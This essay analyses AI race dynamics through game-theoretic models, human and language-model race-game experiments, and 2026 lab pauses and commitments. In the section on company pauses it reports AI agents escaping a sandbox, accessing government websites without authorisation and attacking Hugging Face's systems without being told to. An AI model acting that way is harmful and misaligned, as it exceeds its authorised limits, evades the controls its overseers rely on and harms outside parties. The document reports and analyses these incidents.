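In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for this example, both firms go all the way to 3.5. Perfect information keeps the race from going on forever, but the firms still end up far from the point they would choose together, because each factors in the customers it hopes to take from the other.

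### When news of a stop is slow

If a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, the firm that stops first takes a risk, because its rival keeps advancing and taking its customers while the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which a firm's own progress raises its income at a rate of 0.5 a year and its rival's progress lowers that income at a rate of 0.25. The discount rate is 0.1, and the hazard rate is 1, so a disaster comes after an average of one year of racing.

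A firm's future is worth 10 years of its current income if both firms stop now, about 1.2 years if both race for ever, and about 0.7 if it stops and its rival never does. If news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive, neither firm gains by stopping alone, so they may race for ever. Both may still stop if each expects the other to, so slow news makes ruin possible but not inevitable. If news arrives faster, two rational firms always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop second, so they may race for a while after both should have stopped.

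Fifteen years is a generous limit. The news would usually come too late to prevent a disaster, but stopping together is worth so much more than racing that even a small chance of stopping together is enough. The limit is shorter for impatient firms and for milder dangers. With a discount rate of 0.3 and a hazard rate of 0.6, the limit is about 28 months.

### When firms don't trust each other

A firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever it learns. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", but a firm that was certain there was no danger would behave the same way.

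Rational firms can either stop together at an agreed moment or stop one after the other, with the second stopping when it learns that the first has. Faster news makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also makes it more tempting to break an agreement to stop together, because a firm loses less by racing on until it has proof that its rival has stopped. If the rival does stop on time, waiting for proof lowers the firm's payoff from 10 to 5.5 when news takes two years, but only to 9.6 when it takes a month.

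The table shows how confident a firm must be that its rival is rational before each way of stopping is worthwhile. It uses Fudenberg and Koh's numbers, with a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard rate of 1.

| Average delay before news of a stop | Stopping together | Stopping first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 8% |
| 1 month | 52% | 5% |

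With a two-year delay, the outcome depends on the probability each firm assigns to its rival being rational. Below 9 percent, the firms race to ruin in every equilibrium. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may both stop immediately or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 17 percent, a firm would rather stop first than race forever, so an endless race becomes less likely. If the odds that a rival is rational are twice what a firm needs to stop first, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most one quarter.

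Better transparency can do harm before it does good. Suppose two firms each think there is an 8.3 percent chance that the other is rational. If news about a rival takes four years to arrive, they can stop together. Once the delay falls below about 28 months, each would rather wait for proof before stopping, so both keep racing and end in disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about seven months.

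The same thing can happen between less suspicious firms. With the discount rate of 0.3 and the hazard rate of 0.6 used above, firms that are 65 percent sure of each other can stop together if news takes more than about 23 months to arrive. They can't stop at all if it takes between 15 and 23 months, but they can stop together if it takes less than 15. In Fudenberg and Koh's later model of pacing, where firms can restart and neither suspects the other of being crazy, a shorter delay only helps.

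*Racing to Ruin* also assumes that stopping ends the danger. If existing models stay dangerous, as with Gan's state hazard, stopping only keeps the hazard from growing. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm in this case stops when the proportional gain in profits from further progress is no more than the increase in the hazard rate divided by the sum of the discount rate and the current hazard rate. Suppose the discount rate is 0.1 and another unit of progress would add 10 percent to profits and 0.05 to the hazard rate. If the hazard rate is 0.2, the threshold is 17 percent and the firm stops. If the hazard rate is already 0.5, the threshold is 8 percent and the firm continues, because it has less expected future profit to protect.

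### Which information makes a race safer

Learning more about rivals does not always make a race safer, and the risks differ for information about capability and information about restraint. News of a rival's capability changes what a lab thinks it can gain by cutting corners. It reduces the pressure to do so when the gap turns out to be wide and the laggard has little hope, and increases it when a decisive race turns out to be close. News of a rival's restraint lets a lab make its own restraint conditional on the rival's. This does harm when the news comes fast enough that labs are tempted to wait for proof of each other's restraint, but too slowly for either to show restraint first safely.

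An agreement to stop should therefore let labs confirm quickly that their rivals have stopped, while revealing little about how capable those rivals' models are. An inspector could confirm that a lab's training runs had ended without publishing how well its latest model performed. If the inspector also published the model's performance, a rival might discover that it was close enough to overtake the lab.

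An inspector can verify a complete stop without knowing how to measure progress, but a slowdown is harder to verify. A lab that halves its computing power but finds a training method twice as efficient hasn't slowed down. To check that a rival is keeping to an agreed pace, labs need a shared measure of capability that covers unreleased models.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal that avoids part of this problem. The leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up the most dangerous research, much as countries without nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. The laggard could always resume racing, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. The deal can survive imperfect monitoring, but when the rewards for leading are high, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager leave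 open how to measure research gains, but suggest that the leader could hand over everything it had found up to a certain date, so that nobody would have to agree on how much progress that was.

One trial would help show which of these models best describes AI labs. Each lab would first privately predict how the labs' best systems would rank. Evaluators with access to unreleased models would then give those systems the same tests. If the predictions were accurate, the labs would already know their positions, and publishing the results would change little. If most labs had overestimated their rivals, publishing the results could make the race safer, unless they showed that the race was close.

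The second would measure how quickly outsiders notice a change of pace. A lab could pause or start a large training run on a date it had told only to a referee, and inspectors would try to detect the change. By Fudenberg and Koh's numbers, a one-month delay in detection would let a lab stop first even if it had very little trust in its rivals. With a two-year delay, it would need more than three times as much trust.

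## How people and language models play race games

Nobody has run either trial on AI labs, but researchers have had people and language models play small race games for money or points. The players' choices show whether they respond to prizes, dangers and rivals as modelers assume.

### A race between two companies

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, and 340 finished. Each person represented a company competing with one other company for "technological supremacy", and the instructions didn't mention AI.

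In every round, each player chose either a safe step, which moved them forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moved them forward by 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2. If the players were level, they shared the money.

Players also earned a little in each round. As in Han and colleagues' model, they divided a market income of 4 in proportion to their speed, and a safe step cost 1:

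| Player's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe step | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe step | 2.4 | 2 |

An unsafe step therefore earns 1.4 more whatever the rival does. At the end, however, the winner, or each player in a tie, may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback is the share of that player's steps that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, a winner with three unsafe steps out of nine would face a 20 percent risk.

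The next table gives a player's expected earnings if both players stick to one kind of step throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, unsafe steps are better for each player and slightly better for the pair. In the other two groups, the table shows a coordination game like the one in the RAND model, because each player does best by matching the rival and both are better off when both choose safe steps.

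But a player can also mix safe and unsafe steps, and one unsafe step is enough to beat a rival who is always safe. In a nine-round race, that step brings a 10 percent risk of a setback even in the 90 percent group, and the player can expect 99 units instead of 59. So a player who promises to be safe whatever the rival does gives the rival a reason to take one unsafe step.

Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added two strategies that copy the rival's last step, one starting safe and the other unsafe. Among the four strategies, the equilibrium in the 10 and 60 percent groups is to start unsafe and stay unsafe against a rival who does the same. In the 90 percent group, it is to start safe and then copy. A copier whose rival is always unsafe finishes half a step behind and keeps about 17 units without any risk, whereas a player who ties with that rival can expect only 7 because winning is so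 dangerous in this group.

Even this equilibrium depends on limiting players to four strategies. Against a copier in the 90 percent group, a player who takes one unsafe step in the fifth round can expect about 61 units, rather than the 59 from staying safe, because the race may end before the copier responds.

### What people did

*Humans Are More Diverse* reports predictions from the experimenters' model of a population where successful strategies spread. When selection is strong, the model predicts that 99, 98 and 2 percent of steps will be unsafe at the three levels of risk. From the second round on, the people in the experiment chose unsafe steps 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time. The model predicted that raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent would nearly eliminate unsafe steps, but people chose them just as often. In the 90 percent group, two players who were always unsafe could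 expect about 14 pence each from the race, compared with about £1.18 if both were always safe.

People facing a 10 percent risk took more unsafe steps than those facing higher risks, but this is weak evidence that the level of risk affected behavior. The experimenters added the 10 percent risk group after seeing how the others had behaved. About 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the group facing a 60 percent risk and 43 percent in the group facing a 90 percent risk. The differences between the groups were no longer significant once the analysis controlled for nationality and other personal characteristics.

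People's general attitude to risk didn't explain their choices either. Before the race, each player chose one of six gambles, from a guaranteed payment to a coin toss between 2 and 70 units. Players who chose the riskier gambles were no more likely to take unsafe steps.

The rival's last step mattered more. When a player's own last step was safe, the odds that their next step would be unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival's last step was unsafe as if it was safe. Part of this difference may reflect differences between pairs rather than players copying their rivals. In an analysis that gave each pair its own baseline, the odds were only about a third higher, and the effect just missed statistical significance.

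The evidence for the finding in the study's title is weaker still. The effect of falling behind depends on what both players did in the previous round, as these figures, calculated from the study's fullest analysis, show:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe step for each step further behind |
|---|---|
| Both were safe | +34% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | +8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | −16% |
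| Both were unsafe | −19% |

The evidence that falling behind made people less careful is significant only when both players had just been safe (p = 0.048), and that result disappears if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. In a simpler analysis that averages over the four situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to take an unsafe step.

These data could still hide a real effect of being ahead or behind. Players get ahead by taking unsafe steps, so many leaders are people who like unsafe steps and many followers are people who avoid them. An experiment could separate the effect of position from this difference in preferences by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

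### Do followers try harder?

Older experiments on patent races, in which players pay for research and don't have to choose between speed and safety, mostly find that followers don't try harder. *Racing with uncertainty: A patent race experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model, which predicted that leaders would invest more than followers and that the race would turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly. Players who were level invested more when they were closer to the end, though Zizzo suspected that people just invest more as they make progress.

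In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) gave some players a head start. They found that players tried hardest when they were level, and that leaders tried harder than followers. Starting behind also lowered a player's chance of winning. In *Understanding perpetual R&D races* (2010), Breitmoser and colleagues ran endless races and found that investment was likewise highest when the players were close. A wish to beat the rival explained little of this. A better explanation was that people make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lose them more.

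Followers gave up in some patent races but perhaps gambled in the AI race. This may be because a follower in a patent race pays for extra research whether or not it catches up, while an unsafe step in the AI race raises the follower's income at once and its risk matters only if the follower draws level or wins. A real lab that is behind may face both incentives, since it needs more computing power to catch up but can save time by skipping tests.

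The expected length of the race also affects followers. In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) paired people who could invest to move one step ahead. The leader earned a monopoly income and the follower earned nothing. Players who were tied split all of that income, split half of it, or earned nothing, depending on how strong the experimenters had made the competition.

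Fiercer competition made tied players invest more, because they had more to gain by getting ahead. Followers invested less, because catching up would earn them less. Competition reduced followers' investment more when the game had an 80 percent chance of ending after each round than when it had a 10 percent chance. A follower in the shorter game can expect little time to turn a tie into a lead. If the same is true of AI labs, a distant or missing finish line would keep trailing labs in the race for longer.

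### Paying too much to win

People in contest experiments also spend more than the theory predicts. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 studies of the Tullock contest and found significant overspending in 28 of them. The median excess was 72 percent. With two players and a prize of 100, each would spend 43 instead of the predicted 25.

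Overspending grows with the number of players. In one experiment in the review, people overspent by 30 percent in contests with two players, 61 percent with four, and 230 percent with nine. The formula for the Tullock contest implies that the nine players together spent nearly three times the value of the prize.

Some of this comes from confusion. In an experiment where the equilibrium spend was 22.5, people who could spend up to 60 spent 29.3 on average, while people who could spend only up to 40 averaged 21. Those averages are close to the 30 and 20 that random choices would produce. When Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Turocy (2019) presented the contest as an ordinary raffle with tickets, people started with lower bids and moved more quickly towards the most profitable ones.

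But people also seem to like winning. Sheremeta told players that they would have to pay their bids and would get nothing for winning, then asked them to bid once more. More than 40 percent still bid, and those who bid more in this round had also tended to bid more for the real prize. If the heads of AI labs feel the same way about being first, they may race hard even if Arbel and Tokson are right that the winner gains little.

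These two explanations have different implications for AI companies. Companies with professional analysts should make fewer simple mistakes than students in a laboratory, but their leaders are no less likely to love winning. And if confused players spend more when they have more to spend, AI labs could make large spending mistakes with the billions that investors have given them.

### Language models in the same race

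In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* reported how seven language models played the AI race against copies of themselves. The table compares five of these models with the people in the original experiment.

| Share of unsafe steps | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
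| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The three Gemini models took more unsafe steps than people on average, but they responded more to the level of risk. GPT-5-nano was cautious at every level, even at 10 percent, where caution costs a pair of players money. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human averages.

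The other two models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, came from Anthropic. Opus 5 almost always took unsafe steps when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never did when it was 90 percent. Each is the better choice at that risk level for a pair that sticks to one kind of step. Sonnet 5 was more cautious overall, with 22 percent unsafe steps in the first five rounds compared with 33 percent for Opus 5.

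A model can match the human average without playing like people. The researchers sorted the first five rounds of each player's race into 11 common patterns, based on both players' steps and the gap between them. People's races included all 11 patterns, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's races didn't fit any pattern.

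The best predictor of a player's next move also differed among the models. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, it was the rival's last step. For GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk. Simulating an industry with copies of one model would therefore miss most of the variety among human players and might get their reactions to each other wrong.

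The rate of unsafe steps showed no clear trend as the number of companies increased. GPT-5-nano took unsafe steps 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano took them 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Adding companies also makes safety less affordable, because more of them divide the same market. If all are safe, each earns 0.33 a round with three companies but loses 0.2 a round with five. These results therefore can't isolate the effect of having more rivals.

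GPT-5-nano did take more risks when it was behind in these larger races. In last place, 33 percent of its steps were unsafe, compared with 20 percent in the lead. But the pattern reversed when the researchers told it to act as an executive with a moderate or high appetite for risk. For every model tested with such instructions, going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe steps by 50 to 98 percentage points.

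It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 37 percent about the current state of a race and 17 percent about expected earnings. Its choices also changed with the story around the game, even when the rules stayed the same. A low share of unsafe steps may therefore mean that a model is responding to the word "unsafe" rather than weighing the danger.

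### What players know about the end and the prize

Neither AI race study varied how much players knew about the end or the prize. All players knew that the winner would get 100 units and that the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward. How fast anyone moved didn't affect when the race ended, so there was no finish line that a faster player could reach sooner.

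Some experiments have an uncertain end but no safety choice. Brookins, Ryvkin and Smyth (2021), in *Indefinitely repeated contests*, compared people who knew how many contests they would play with people whose series could stop at random, keeping the expected number the same. In theory, players who know which contest is the last have no reason to hold back in it, and therefore none in the one before, and so on back to the first. When the end is random, there may always be another contest where they can punish a rival who spends too much. People spent less when the end was random, which supports the idea that restraint is easier in a race with no known end.

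But the effect may not be reliable. An earlier version of the study by Brookins and colleagues, with different participants and less clear instructions, found no significant difference. Smyth and Rodet (2023), in *Cooperation in indefinite games*, tested a prisoner's dilemma and a slightly more complicated game, and found no significant difference between a fixed and a random end in either. The expected length of a random series did matter, though in the more complicated game only once people had some experience.

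The closest test of an unclear prize is the experiment by Deck and colleagues, which compared contests with certain, risky and ambiguous prizes. But its players chose only how much to bid. No study described here varies what players know about the finish line or the prize in a race where speed is dangerous.

### An experiment that would test the question

To test directly whether doubt about the finish line makes people careful, experimenters could adapt the AI race so that it ends when someone completes a certain number of steps. They would draw this number at random from 9 to 15 for each pair. One group would learn the number before the race, a second would know only that all seven numbers were equally likely, and a third would know only that it lay between 9 and 15. The races would otherwise be identical. If doubt does make people careful, the share of unsafe steps should be lower in the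 second group than in the first. Any difference between the second and third groups would be the effect of ambiguity, meaning not knowing the odds.

To test doubt about the prize, experimenters should vary the loser's payment rather than the winner's. Making the winner's 100 units uncertain would have little effect on a risk-neutral player, because a setback destroys the winnings too. The loser could receive 50 units in one group, and either 0 or 100 with equal odds in another. The expected-prize view predicts the same behaviour in both. In a third group, players would know only that the loser's payment was between 0 and 100. Pessimists would then assume that losing pays nothing and race harder.

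The setback should also hit both players in some groups. In the published experiment, the loser never suffers from the winner's carelessness. The climate threshold experiments had a shared disaster, but nobody in them was racing for a prize. Sharing the setback could change behaviour a lot, because it removes the benefit of losing on purpose. In the 90 percent group, a copier facing an always unsafe rival would expect to keep less than 2 of its 17 units, whereas it would expect 7 if it were unsafe from the start. The same problem arises in Tan's model, where holding back doesn't protect a country from its rival's AI.

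Such an experiment would need about 185 people in each group, compared with 97 to 136 in the original's main analysis, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 7 percentage points. This estimate is based on how much players varied in the original experiment, and the number would be higher if partners influence each other.

Higher stakes would help as well. Most of the players in these experiments were students or people recruited online, and someone who risks £2 for the fun of winning may not take the same risk with a company. Research managers playing for a month's salary would better show how labs behave, though even they would know that a setback couldn't hurt anyone outside the game.

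## What AI companies have done when safety cost them speed

AI companies choose between speed and safety with far more at stake than £2. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work on new models for safety reasons. Both have written rules that let them do less for safety if their rivals are less careful. These cases are limited evidence because there are only a handful of them, most of the information comes from the companies themselves, and each case has several possible explanations.

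### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the precautions the company promises to take with models that have dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

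This makes sense for some dangers but not for others. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards at OpenAI will stop few of them. Losing control of a model is different, because each lab's model adds its own danger, so one lab's carelessness doesn't excuse another's. If two labs each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one of them does is 19 percent.

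If two companies both followed OpenAI's rule, neither could cause the other to weaken its safeguards, because neither could set its own below the other's. But a third company with weak safeguards could lead both to lower theirs almost to its level, much as the most reckless firm determines the restrictions for all firms in Polborn's model.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in the version it adopted in February 2026. TIME reported at the time that Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were rushing ahead.

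A promise to slow down when ahead resembles the pacing profile in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader waits for its rival. But a lab can only keep such a promise if it knows it is ahead, and labs have no agreed way to measure that. If three labs each believed they were second, none would be obliged to wait.

These clauses show that both companies expected competition to put pressure on their safety rules, but not that either has given in to it. Reports about testing come closer to showing that a company has. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. People involved blamed competition, while OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. Both could be right, and the length of a test matters less than the share of dangerous behaviour it catches.

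A more serious report came out in September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises a New York Times story that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the story is accurate, the executives put something ahead of safety, most likely speed. It would still help to know how many other warnings they received, and how many of those concerned problems that never occurred.

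### A request from the labs' own staff

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei. They wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing this progress.

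The signatories asked for the option of slowing down, not for an immediate slowdown. They said every company and country faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

That fits both a prisoner's dilemma, where players need penalties to cooperate, and a coordination game, where they may only need reassurance. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge is valuable in a coordination game but makes no difference in a one-off dilemma.

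Signing a statement is easy, however. When the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments didn't know where the danger was, they pledged about twice as many chips as they contributed. A better test is what the companies did when slowing down meant giving something up.

### What prompted the pauses

| Date in 2026 | What the company did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI announced a pause in some of its frontier training | An unreleased model had escaped from its sandbox |
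| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| September 28 | OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not met OpenAI's safety standard |
| November 30 | Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | Anthropic wanted better security and alignment, and said there had been no incident |

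Axios reported that OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources into safety in August.

OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September, its second pause in three months (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). The dates come from the company's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI had just disclosed cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. The company said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. It now trains its most advanced models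 without live internet access.

During the pause OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The delay followed a danger that researchers saw before release, the kind of warning labs would need if they were approaching a danger threshold.

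A company that cares only about profit could have made all of OpenAI's decisions. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm takes another step if the proportional gain in its future profits exceeds the risk of disaster. Suppose a step would raise profits by 4 percent, and the firm thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 5 percent. The average is 3 percent, so the firm goes ahead. It then has an accident that would be five times as likely if the risk were 5 percent than if it were 1 percent. Its estimate rises to 4.3 percent, so it stops until it has made the next step safer.

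OpenAI also bore part of the risk itself, since an AI agent that breaks into somebody else's computers can bring its developer lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. In the models, competition does the most damage when a lab's rivals and the public bear most of the risk. OpenAI's pauses therefore show that a lab will give up some speed when it sees a danger that could hurt its own business, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would treat a catastrophe that it had never seen and that would hurt everyone.

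No company said it had slowed down because winning now seemed less valuable. Companies that are raising money have little reason to say so, but their fundraising also suggests that this was not the reason. Basu reports that during the September pause OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In several of the earlier models, doubt about the prize reduces spending, but it had evidently not discouraged these companies' investors.

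The September pause lasted 11 days. During it, on September 29, OpenAI presented a range of new products, including a personal assistant. The pause delayed future models, but the company could keep selling its existing ones.

### Amodei's three steps

In September, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the attack happened during internal tests of the models' hacking abilities, for which OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and targeted Hugging Face without being told to.

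Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought every AI company should respond as if the incident had been its own. A lab would do this if it treated a rival's accident as information about a shared hazard rather than a chance to get ahead.

Amodei's other reason for slowing down was that automated AI research makes AI more dangerous. Such automation could also make a lead grow, which is the basis of Aschenbrenner's case for racing, so a lab that thought only about the prize would speed up. Amodei called for a slower pace, though he wanted most of the slowdown to come through coordination.

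His plan has three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check safety practices from within.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

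Anthropic committed to the step that would slow it down least and left limits on pace to joint action. The evaluators could still make joint action easier by telling one company whether another had really slowed down. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, quick detection can make restraint possible, but it can also tempt firms to wait for proof.

In November OpenAI began a similar programme, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce take part in the pilot. OpenAI may have been matching Anthropic, but in the meantime it had also signed an agreement at the White House that called for outside audits. It is also much easier to match a rival's use of evaluators than to match a delay.

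Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about future dangers. He argued that with today's models, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This agrees with Gan's condition that delay helps only if safety researchers use the time well. But it also means that a lab can support pacing in principle and still decide that the right time has not yet come.

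### What the White House Accord leaves free

On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies accepted four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team is to check that the monitoring works. An independent outsider is to assess the controls, and a committee of independent board members is to oversee all of this and make sure the company fixes any problems.

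The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though according to its text, governments might later turn its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only a start, and Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility for safety.

None of these four layers limits how fast a company trains new models or how soon it uses them to build the next ones. An auditor can find that a company's controls don't work, but the company decides whether to stop. Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Better controls without a limit on speed may help less than they seem to, since Gan's simulated labs went faster when all of them had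 to do more safety research.

The accord can't show whether AI companies would slow down together, because slowing down wasn't one of its terms. If the companies used the meetings to agree on a pace, the meetings could matter more than the controls.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay is the best example of a company showing restraint without an accident to prompt it. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to the main passage, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay runs from November to January, mainly to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.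 Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Better security protects Anthropic's lead as well as the public, because a thief who copies the model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. Commercial interest is a weaker explanation for the company's alignment work, although customers also prefer models that follow instructions.

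In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gives a median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. He thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company will know more when it starts the training run.

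If customers choose whichever company released the best model most recently, Anthropic could lose a lot of business by launching six weeks late. The public gains only about three days before dangerous AI arrives, plus whatever the company achieves with the extra time. Most of the race models treat speed as a single quantity, so a firm that gives up some of it reduces the danger accordingly, but a real lab can lose a lot of business by slowing down and still do little to delay the danger.

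Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has paused model launches and will experiment with a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

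These waits would have a larger effect because they apply to each new generation of models:

| Measure | Median delay to fully automated AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are Lifland's estimates, and they assume that the waits last throughout the period of rapid self-improvement. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, during the wait. Even the law that Amodei proposes would therefore delay superintelligence by about four months, not the year or two he hoped for in September.

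Anthropic is willing to wait 14 days on its own, and it says it would accept a wait of 60 to 90 days if its rivals had to do the same. That fits Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, in which slowing down alone is worse for a firm than slowing down together with its rival. The comparison isn't perfect, since Anthropic knows that Congress may never pass the law requiring the longer wait.

OpenAI has also made conditional offers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) relays a September 11 Bloomberg report that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a pause with rival labs. Nine days later OpenAI paused alone. The lack of an agreement didn't prevent the pause, but it may explain why the pause was short.

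By December OpenAI was proposing shared thresholds that labs would cross only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on ai-today.org. OpenAI also decided to publish how its perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts text, have changed over time, and hopes this will help labs agree on a measure of progress. Perplexity is easy to compare but incomplete, since training can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. Publishing the scores would also show rivals how close they were, which can make a decisive race more dangerous.

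### Other reasons to slow down

A company may slow down because it helps with recruitment. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies, he says, then tend to become interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. If it works as he describes, a delay may make up for some of the lost speed by attracting researchers who help Anthropic compete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead on safety, which encourages others to race too.

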